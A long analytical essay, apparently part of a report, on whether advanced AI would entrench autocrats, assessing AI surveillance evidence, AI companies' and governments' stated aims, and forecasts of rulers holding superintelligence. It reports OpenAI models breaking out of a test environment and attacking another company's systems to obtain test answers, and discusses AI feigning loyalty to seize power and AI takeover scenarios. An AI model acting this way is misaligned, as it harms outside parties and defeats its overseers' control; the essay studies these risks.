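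What people think is harder to measure, because they know the ruler is watching. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". In a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang tested an AI censorship system using data from China. It was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression, because frightened people had left less useful information in the data. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought and a ruler would most need the system. Yang found that more data wouldn't easily fix this.

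A more capable model might still learn something from what people search for, buy or avoid saying. But the model could also flatter the ruler, as courtiers do. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A ruler who punishes bad news could unknowingly train a model not to report it.

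Censorship may have a similar effect. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that Chinese models won't answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests, and that Russia wants its own models to reflect patriotism and service to the Fatherland. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for private use, much as Shlapentokh thought Soviet leaders kept a more realistic ideology for themselves. This would help only a ruler willing to listen, as Putin apparently was not before he invaded Ukraine.

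### Evidence from AI in current autocracies

So far, AI has mainly affected the public's ability to constrain rulers. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched records of unrest across China with government purchases of facial-recognition software. Local governments bought more of it in the months after protests. To test whether the software reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest was followed by less unrest in places that had bought more of the software. The firms that won the contracts also later developed more software, including commercial products, so repression seems to have helped the industry that supplied it.

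Using the weather makes it less likely that the result merely reflects differences between calm and restless cities. The evidence is still indirect. The data came from news reports, and cities that bought cameras might also have become better at keeping protests out of the news.

In Russia, facial recognition has helped police arrest hundreds of people, according to a Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases described in The Signal's *The other AI* (2023). Police first used it to find people who had joined demonstrations, and after the invasion of Ukraine they began using it to stop people on their way to one. In June 2026, according to Global Voices, a court sentenced a 15-year-old girl to 70 hours of compulsory labour in a case that began when she wrote "Navalny" on a bus stop. Facial recognition makes it practical to pursue acts that would once have been too trivial to investigate.

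AI also reduces the need for informers. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 173,081 informal collaborators, together about one for every 62 people. Diario Las Américas' *La dictadura ya no necesita soplones* (The dictatorship no longer needs informers) contrasts this with a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic found that two groups working for Iran's regime had used Claude to monitor and profile about 6,400 Iranians in a year. Each file in the system they supplied had a section for "action" against the person profiled. The operation was tiny compared with the Stasi's, but it took far fewer people.

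Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that prediction has a built-in weakness, which they call the calibration dilemma. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low one catches many harmless people and may provoke a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. In an invented city of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom would organise a protest, the results might look like this:

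| System | Organisers flagged | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 900 | 100,000 |
| High threshold | 400 | 1,000 |
| Much better AI, new threshold | 900 | 1,000 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that better engineering won't remove the choice, especially as people adapt by wearing masks or using coded language. But the last row shows that it could make the choice much less painful. The dilemma also restrains only rulers who have something to fear from the harmless people they arrest, so it would have done little to limit Stalin's arrest quotas.

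Their main example is China's sudden retreat from Zero-COVID after the protests of November 2022. They see it as a case of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control too far and then abruptly loosens it. The protests show that a state with very advanced surveillance can misjudge how much people will put up with. But the protests are weaker evidence about prediction, because people were protesting against lockdowns the government had openly imposed, not against an algorithm's mistakes.

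*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) distinguishes surveillance from enforcement. A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to make the arrest, and police officers can shirk, disobey or defect. If the police refused to act, as the Romanian army did in 1989, knowing every protester's name wouldn't save the ruler. Only machines that could make arrests would remove this constraint.

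National scores for digital repression have risen on average, but they don't show how much of the rise AI caused. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They regard AI as a big factor, because it lets security forces search far more information and is becoming cheap enough for poorer governments. But the score also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, which don't require AI. Feldstein and Joshi also cite Hungary, where new channels of communication helped voters remove a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters organised online and forced their leaders from office. None of the three had a surveillance state like China's, so these cases are weak evidence about whether such protests could succeed in China.

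### Constraints that would remain

Foreign powers might become more important as domestic constraints weaken. Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI themselves, so they have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the United Arab Emirates' largest AI data centre, which leaves the country's rulers exposed to decisions by the American government. In June 2026, that government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The company couldn't tell who was foreign, so it shut off access for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. Gunitsky compares renting AI with hiring foreign guards, as the Byzantine emperors did because foreigners had no allies at court. Renting AI may likewise protect a ruler from a palace coup, but it lets a foreign government cut off the ruler's access.

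Foreign rivals can constrain a country that builds its own AI. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on AI far beyond human ability would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. This constraint could also disappear. Forethought considers it possible that very rapid progress would put one country so far ahead that no other could resist it, and that whoever controlled that country could then dominate the rest.

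The ruler would also have to control the AI. Schneier recounts that in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked another company's systems to get the test answers. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, but it had not told the models to leave the environment. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns in GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* that China may be dangerously overconfident about controlling the technology. Forethought describes how AI that only appeared loyal might help someone seize power and then remove them. A ruler who had replaced every human guard with AI would have no people left to defend them against it.

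Developers could also design AI systems to restrain a ruler. A military system that puts the law above its commander might refuse an illegal order, as a general might, and every copy of it would refuse together. Forethought expects pressure to build systems this way, but also expects heads of state and company executives to push for systems that obey them. Whether AI restrains rulers therefore depends largely on who writes the systems' rules and whether outsiders can check that the systems follow them.

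## Testing the stated aims of AI companies and governments

The people most likely to write those rules work at a few AI companies and in two governments, and they have published what they want the technology for. An observer can test these statements much like a dictator's doctrine, by finding a case where the stated aim conflicted with money, competition or control and checking which the leaders chose. A company's winning coalition is roughly its investors, its largest customers and the researchers it can't replace, so leaders who anger them for a principle probably believe in it. But leaders of a company or government may disagree with one another, and their successors may have different aims.

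### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. In its 2018 charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

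OpenAI soon had to weigh the charter's aims against its need for money. In 2019, it set up a subsidiary that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business, and SoftBank later reserved the right to shrink its investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the board and received about 26% of the shares. The restructuring also removed the cap on returns.

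Whether this helped or harmed the non-profit depends on how valuable AI becomes. Suppose investors' capped claims came to $1 trillion. If the business were worth $500 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules, and its 26% is worth $130 billion. If the business were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, and its 26% is worth $2.6 trillion. OpenAI's leaders therefore gave up most of what the non-profit would receive if AI became extremely valuable, which is the outcome the original promise was made for. In return, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gained wealth it can use immediately, and it has initially committed $25 billion to curing diseases and reducing AI's risks. The non-profit still controls the business, but this is weak evidence of what the leaders wanted, because they first proposed to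 end that control.

The pledge to stop competing required no sacrifice in 2018, when no rival was close to building AGI. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but the principles that the company published that April don't mention stepping aside, according to a comparison on index.vn. OpenAI has also removed the word "safely" from its official mission, a change that *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces to the 2024 version.

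### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes their aim as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and leads others to compete on safety.

Anthropic's best-known commitment dates from 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this unilateral promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might not be able to provide the strongest protections alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)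 adds that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A promise to pause unilaterally matters most when rivals keep going, so dropping it for that reason removes much of its value. Anthropic also dropped its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the protections to become very costly or impossible. An insincere company would have done the same, but so might a sincere one that thought the world was safer with a careful developer in the lead.

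Anthropic replaced the promise with a narrower one. It will delay development if it has a model that can do the work of all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may resume development sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges for itself whether these conditions hold.

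On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of "quietly" weakening its safety pledges and of lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

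The first accusation has good support. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next, in a "virtuous cycle" that may give it a competitive advantage. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it did so openly and published its reasons. Its record on lobbying is mixed. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that the company sought changes to SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, and never formally endorsed it, but publicly backed a later transparency law, SB 53. The Center for AI Safety says this is because Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

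Anthropic did not immediately comment for The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Two months earlier, after a researcher had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

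The critics have interests too. Dellinger (2026) points out in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* that one signatory of their statement co-founded the rival company xAI, and that another wants AI to advance as fast as possible and fears that safety rules would shut out competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that many safety groups agreed with the statement but were afraid of losing funding if they signed. If so, their silence is hard to interpret for the same reason as that of a dictator's allies, who may also be afraid to speak.

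Some evidence points towards sincere belief. When the researcher resigned, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). The statement was awkward for Anthropic because it came shortly before a share sale. Anthropic also went to court rather than drop limits on the American military's use of its models, which put it in conflict with a powerful customer. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Like a dictator's modest income, the pledge is evidence against greed but not against a wish for power, especially since the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues that donations from Anthropic's leaders already discourage safety groups from criticising the company.

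### Google DeepMind

When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly got a promise that the military wouldn't use their technology. They later sought a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. The request suggests that the founders took the danger seriously, but Demis Hassabis, who still runs DeepMind, stayed after the refusal.

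Google made a broader promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Maven, the military system that now suggests targets. It let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, with rivals seeking military work, it removed that pledge from its principles. Hassabis and another executive defended the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help protect national security. They may well have believed this, but the change also opened a large market to Google. The original pledge is weak evidence of the executives' aims because they made it under pressure from staff who were hard to replace.

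### The United States and China

Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His conduct mostly matches this aim. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, Trump refused on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration had also backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected, and had demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on military use.

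The Trump administration's goal of dominance in AI conflicted with making money from computer chips. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for keeping advanced chips from foreign adversaries. That December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, so the decision doesn't prove that Trump cared more about money than dominance.

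China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and described AI as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. Its purchases of facial-recognition software fit the second aim. The two aims conflicted in 2023, when it drafted rules requiring chatbots' output to be true and accurate. After companies and experts objected, the government helped its industry by requiring only effective measures to improve accuracy and by exempting systems that were not open to the public. But it would not give up political control, and kept the requirement to uphold "core socialist values".

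China's statements to foreigners are harder to test. It says that AI should be open and shared, and in July 2025 it proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. But a country that is behind in AI would gain from sharing whether or not its leaders believed in it. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". But Amodei had paired it with tighter limits on China's access to chips, so even a Chinese leader who sincerely feared advanced AI might have rejected it.

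Both governments say they want to win, and little in their conduct suggests otherwise. This is the most believable of their stated aims, and it also promises the least. Their sincerity does not reassure anyone who fears what the winner would do.

### Why sincere and insincere developers act alike

A dictator who has escaped his allies' control can usually reveal his aims safely, but AI developers are not yet in that position. If one stops development, investors can fund its rivals and researchers can join them. Governments can also punish a developer. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would favour it. Within a week, Amodei issued *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), which 404 Media read as an attempt to calm investors.

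Suppose an observer thinks a developer has a 50% chance of being sincere. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 60% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would drop a promise to pause when rivals were close behind. If the developer drops its promise in that situation, the observer should lower that chance only to 40%.

The argument that "we must lead in order to make it safe" has the same weakness. Amodei writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and Hassabis and the American government also want democracies to lead. If the argument is right, a sincere developer should move fast, but an insincere one would also repeat it to justify moving fast. The argument can also justify slowing down, because a slowdown could help a leader to keep its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slower industry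 when his own company was winning.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their fears of AI. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that they would be willing to give up control of it, since someone who sincerely thinks AI could kill everyone may be especially reluctant to let anyone else build it.

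### Acts that would tell them apart

Suppose that, while well ahead of their rivals, 20% of sincere developers but only 2% of insincere ones would give an outside body the power to block their models. An observer who thought a developer was 50% likely to be sincere should raise that to 91% after seeing it do this. Several acts could be this informative, but only under certain conditions.

| Act | When it would be strong evidence |
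|---|---|
| Letting an outside body block training or release | The developer is ahead and can't dismiss the body or withdraw |
| Delaying a finished model | Rivals are far behind, and the developer doesn't use the model itself in the meantime |
| Supporting a strict law | The law would stop something the developer plans to do |
| Sharing control of its most capable AI | The people who gain a say are likely to disagree with its leaders |

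The condition about using the model matters because delaying a release can increase a developer's power. Elon Musk suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public while research continued, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The developer would then have abilities that nobody else had.

Amodei has committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which is a step towards outside control. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced at least some form of it. This is riskier for a company than a statement of principle, because evaluators may publish something embarrassing. But the power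 to report is much weaker than the power to stop a project, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually send them away.

A comparable act for a government would be to accept foreign inspection of its data centres, or enforceable limits on its military AI, while it was ahead. The same offer from a government that was behind would be much weaker evidence.

### Rules against helping to seize power

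Developers also train their models to follow written rules, some of which could restrain the developers. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude must never help any person or group to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, it should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such help when power is sought illegitimately, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has a rule against using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life, which neither customers nor users can override.

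The companies, however, can change what their models refuse to do. Anthropic writes Claude's constitution and can rewrite it, and the constitution tells Claude not to resist retraining. Even if Anthropic's leaders were guilty of extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping them but shouldn't deceive them or sabotage their work. Anthropic has a serious reason for this, since a model with mistaken values might otherwise resist correction. But it means that a leader whom Claude had refused could order engineers to train a more obedient version, an option Ceaușescu didn't have when his army stopped shooting.

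The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. People outside the company can read the rules, but they can't easily check which rules a model inside a ministry or a laboratory follows. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that once AI can automate AI research, all developers should have controls that stop even the chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally. It does plan to keep records of all important development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders.

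Anthropic's board must approve changes to the scaling policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that can elect most of the directors. This makes it harder for a chief executive to change the policy alone, but a board may be unable to enforce its decisions when employees and investors resist. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

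## Forecasting what people in control of advanced AI would do

Suppose a company head, a president or a small group gains sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and it obeys every order. Nobody has ever held such power, so forecasters have to rely on arguments about how people behave when nothing stops them and on historical findings that may depend on constraints AI would remove.

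### The optimistic case for a secure ruler

In an online debate in 2026, one writer argued that a sole ruler of this kind would probably treat people well. The argument has five steps:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm, even if they won't sacrifice much for strangers.
2. Past dictators were cruel mainly because they feared losing power, competed for scarce resources or believed false reports.
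3. A ruler with no rivals and an honest superintelligent adviser would have nothing to fear, more wealth than anyone could use and accurate answers to any question.
4. It would then cost the ruler almost nothing to make everyone else prosperous, so even slight goodwill would be enough.
5. Over decades or centuries of safety, criticism and good advice, the ruler's values would improve.

The writer put the chance of a good or very good long-term result at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one, for instance under a sadist, at 1–10%. The writer would still prefer that nobody built such AI yet, and claims only that one ruler would be safer than a world in which many people each have AI that can invent new weapons or seize power.

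Some of the historical evidence supports the second step. False harvest reports made China's famine worse. In the Soviet region of Ryazan, a party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production was severely reduced for years. A ruler who could measure harvests and herds directly would avoid such disasters. In Basu's model, rulers grow more ruthless because their past crimes make it dangerous to leave office. That danger would also disappear if nobody could remove them.

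But fear and ignorance don't explain everything. Leopold II ruled the Congo with almost no limits, while parliament limited his power as king of the Belgians. He treated Belgians tolerably and the Congolese horribly during the same years, so the difference can't have come from his character. Machines could now supply the rubber Leopold wanted, but ending a ruler's need for people's labour may not protect them. American settlers had little need for Native Americans' labour and still drove them off their land. A ruler who could expand into space might eventually have no use for anyone's land, but in the first few decades data centres and power stations could still compete with farms for it.

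The fourth step depends on how generous very rich people are. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. That might earn $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Great wealth doesn't make most people devote themselves to others. But if machines made the economy 10,000 times larger and a ruler gave away 1% of it, everyone else would share 100 times what the whole world produces today.

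### Objections to the optimistic case

Critics replied that the people who win struggles for power are worse than average. The optimist thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others. If 1% are, and they have the same advantage as the ruthless candidates in the earlier promotion example, they would make up about 7% of those at the top, which is within the optimist's own range for a very bad result.

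Indifference is probably more common than sadism. Thorsen estimates that 10–20% of dictators cared about almost nothing except power and wealth. Some of them might not bother to give the order that would make everyone else rich, even if it required no sacrifice, so 90% seems high even as the bottom of the range. But someone who gained power through AI might need technical foresight more than a will to dominate people, and past dictators would then be a poor guide to that person's character.

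Another objection is that comfort makes people complacent. One commenter imagined a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never faces a challenge unless they request one. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult. Even if a ruler with centuries to live would eventually become curious about better ways to live, as the optimist expects, they might do something irreversible first. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that people may one day be able to alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their beliefs. Suppose each year there is a 1% chance that the ruler starts to seriously re-examine their values, and a 3% chance that they make this impossible. The re-examination then has about a 25% chance of coming first, even if the ruler lives forever.

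Rulers whose power is secure still want others to admire them. They could win admiration by giving people good lives, which the optimist thinks would be the easiest way, but they could also have AI design future generations to approve of the regime. Those generations' approval would be sincere, unlike the reverence that Hafez al-Assad made Syrians pretend to feel.

An honest AI adviser would help only a ruler who wanted honest advice. The optimist argues that a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if ordered to, and that the ruler would remember giving the order. But a ruler can knowingly silence criticism, as Mao must have done when he dismissed his defence minister for criticising the Great Leap Forward. Even an honest AI could influence what the ruler came to value. It might truthfully report that the ruler would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist, and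 its choice of which to mention first could change the future.

Finally, nobody could make the ruler listen to opposing arguments. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in public. But AI could become so persuasive that it ruins public debate even where many people share power, and then the ruler's freedom to ignore arguments would matter less.

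### Rulers who want to do harm

The optimistic argument is weakest for rulers who believe they should hurt people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It argues that what powerful people ultimately want will matter more as technology improves. Better technology prevents disease, famine and accidents, so a larger share of the remaining harm will be deliberate. A ruler who is only ambitious may run out of uses for wealth or be willing to share it, but a fanatic may want everyone to live by the same doctrine and enemies to suffer. Obedient AI would make both possible.

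Some researchers have proposed building AI that acts on what a person would want after learning more and thinking longer. Althaus and co-authors doubt that this would help, because a fanatic may not accept that learning more should change anyone's beliefs. They imagine a religious dictator who has ordered the torture and execution of thousands. To enlighten him, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI built to serve his wishes might instead spare him that pain by changing the world to match his beliefs.

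They also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria. They looked for people who gave three answers:

- If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever.
- The most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever.
- At least 1% of humanity deserves this.

Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. This is weak evidence of what anyone would do with power, because ticking a box has no consequences, many participants contradicted themselves, and some people rush through online surveys for the money. But even if only 1% truly wished for eternal punishment, that wish would be about as common as the sadism that worries the optimist.

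The Khmer Rouge's attacks on city dwellers and minorities show that a doctrine can lead rulers to attack people who pose no threat, and nothing about AI makes that less likely. But a similar regime with advanced AI may not end the way past ones did. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies overthrew Hitler and Pol Pot. Medicine that stopped ageing would prevent rulers from dying of old age, and much stronger defences could prevent foreign armies from overthrowing them.

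Fanatics are more likely to seize or steal advanced AI than to build it first. Althaus and co-authors regard only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly under fanatical rule, and these countries produce about 0.5% of the world's output. Dogma can also hold back science, as when Nazi Germany rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics".

### What a ruler loses by having no equals

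A decent ruler who reflected sincerely might still waste most of what the future could offer. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this could happen whether or not there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion. If there are, they may be strange or demanding, and the ruler may not want to follow them. If there aren't, nothing draws different people towards the same conclusions. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, a ruler who reflected for centuries could end up with values that hardly anyone else shared.

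People with different values can often trade. If some want our own galaxy and others would be just as happy with distant ones, both groups can have almost everything they want. A sole ruler has nobody to trade with, so if the ruler doesn't care about animals, for instance, nobody can offer anything in return for treating them better.

A sole ruler also can't pool money with others for a shared cause. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on this cause one-thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. Nobody would give a dollar alone, but if 2,000 people agree to give a dollar each, each gives up $1 for something they value at $2. A ruler with the same preferences would have nobody to make that agreement with, so they would spend the dollar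 on themselves.

This exposes a gap in the optimist's fourth step. Slight goodwill is enough if rulers run out of things they want for themselves, but not if they always want another shrine, galaxy or copy of themselves as much as they wanted the last one.

A Forethought model in *the value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should share power. Most people in the model are "easygoers", who don't care about distant galaxies. A few have the best values and would use those galaxies well, while a few "rivals" would use them for something incompatible. If B people have the best values and R are rivals, then:

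share of the best possible value = B ÷ (B + R)

The share is zero if nobody in power has the best values. If one person in 10,000 has them and one in 10,000 is a rival, the averages are:

| People sharing power | Expected share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% |

A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. After allowing for this and for other benefits of diversity, the ideal number of people in power in the model is between 10,000 and a million. This range depends on guesses about how common each kind of person is, and it assumes that the people in power differ as much as people picked at random. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. The group would also have to keep sharing power, and Boix and Svolik's work suggests that power-sharing lasts only while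 each side can credibly threaten the other.

The 0.01% is compatible with the optimist's 90–99% because the optimist is estimating whether people would approve of their lives, and the model measures how much of the best imaginable future they would get. A rich and contented population could satisfy the optimist and still score almost zero in the model. The optimist's question is more relevant to how ordinary people would fare.

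### Whether an AI in charge would be worse

A ruler who replaced every human guard with AI might lose control of it, so a forecaster also needs to compare a human takeover with an AI takeover. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers train AI models to be helpful and honest. People who seize power may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in AI.

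An AI takeover would mean that training had failed, but perhaps only partly. Suppose developers try to give an AI good values and to make it accept human control. Each effort fails 10% of the time, and the AI takes over only if it doesn't accept control. An AI that takes over would then have a 90% chance of having good values if the failures are independent, and no chance if they always happen together. Davidson thinks the failures may be partly independent, because making an AI accept control could be harder than making it kind.

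Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. Developers increasingly train AI on automatically graded tasks, which may reward getting the job done more than kindness. This concern seems serious, given that OpenAI models attacked another company to get test answers. Davidson also accepts the optimist's point that a human with nothing left to gain by hurting people might behave better once in charge. There is historical evidence about people who seize power but not about AI that does, so comparing the two is less certain than comparing human rulers with each other.

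### How an arrangement could become permanent

In the past, every ruler has eventually died, and successors have often changed course, as Mao's did in China. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how AI could prevent this. Rulers might live indefinitely, or copy their minds into computers. They could also write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and store copies of the AI in several places. If the enforcers' understanding of the rules began to drift, they could consult the original AI, as if judges could ask the framers of the American constitution what they had meant.

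A ruler wouldn't need all this at the start. Ten safe years could be enough to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty for the next forty. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk instead stayed at 10% every decade, the chance of lasting 200 years would be only about 12%.

### Four forecasts

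These forecasts assume the AI does what its controllers tell it to. They are judgements based on the arguments and evidence above, not measured probabilities.

A **secure office-seeker** cares mainly about power and wealth and knows that nobody can take them away. This ruler would gain nothing from persecuting people, so most would probably live comfortably on a small share of an enormous economy, without any say in government. The main danger is neglect. Melnick and colleagues found that public goods declined over leaders' time in office, and most people in oil-rich Equatorial Guinea are poor. Those rulers had limited resources, so this evidence of neglect only partly applies here. It applies best to the first years, when people may still occupy land or use electricity that the ruler wants.

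An office-seeker who expects to die has little reason to care what happens afterwards, and their rule might end in a fight over the succession. If they expected to live for centuries, they would have selfish reasons to make their rule permanent.

Historical evidence is most useful for forecasting the behavior of an office-seeker who fears rivals, because the main constraint, the threat from those rivals, is still in place. Frightened rulers tend to prefer loyal advisers to able ones, and those who may soon lose power have reason to plunder, as armed groups did in Congo. Fear of revolt has sometimes also benefited the public, as in Saudi Arabia in 2011. But if machines do the policing and fighting, the ruler has to fear other people with AI, and ordinary people have little to offer either side.

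Competition would also put generous rulers at a disadvantage. Suppose two rivals start with equal economies. If one reinvests its whole surplus and grows by 20% a year, while the other spends 5% of its surplus on its people and grows by 19%, the first economy will be about 50% larger after 50 years. The optimist expects such contests to end quickly, and even a small share of a fast-growing economy could make people rich. But people would probably fare worse than under a secure office-seeker, and a war could kill many of them. The arrangement is unlikely to last in its original form unless one side wins or defence becomes so easy that neither can attack the other.

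If a **sincere ideologue** controlled advanced AI, the outcome would depend most on the content of the doctrine. Under an inclusive doctrine, people would probably have enough of everything but little freedom to live in ways it doesn't prescribe. Nyerere cared about Tanzania's farmers and still forced them into collectives. Better information might persuade such a ruler to drop a failed policy, but probably not the aim behind it. Most believers are not fanatics, and Thorsen found that policy-seeking dictators were on average less repressive than office-seeking ones.

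An exclusionary doctrine would produce the worst of the four outcomes for the people it condemns. An ideologue in control of advanced AI would not have to work through officials who could stall, as past ideologues did. Whether or not the doctrine is exclusionary, an ideologue would be more likely than an office-seeker to make the arrangement permanent, because ideologues care what happens after they die and may think it reckless to let their successors choose.

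**A group's AI might run on inherited instructions**, written by founders who have since died, retired or given up the ability to change them. People would do well where the founders had foreseen their needs and badly elsewhere, even if nobody wished them harm. The closest historical parallel is China's grain quotas, which officials kept collecting because the rules required it, even after the harvest fell short.

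Human institutions can usually reinterpret their founding texts, as the Kims did with Juche, or break with them. The American constitution of 1787 protected slavery, and it took a civil war to change that. An AI that enforced the original text might have prevented the war and left slavery in place. Of the four arrangements, an AI enforcing a founding text is the most likely to become permanent, because it doesn't depend on any living person.

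### Safeguards for different motives

A safeguard that works on one kind of ruler may do nothing to another.

| Safeguard | Where it could help | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A safe retirement | An office-seeker who fears rivals and trusts the promise | Secure rulers don't need it, and believers want to finish their programme |
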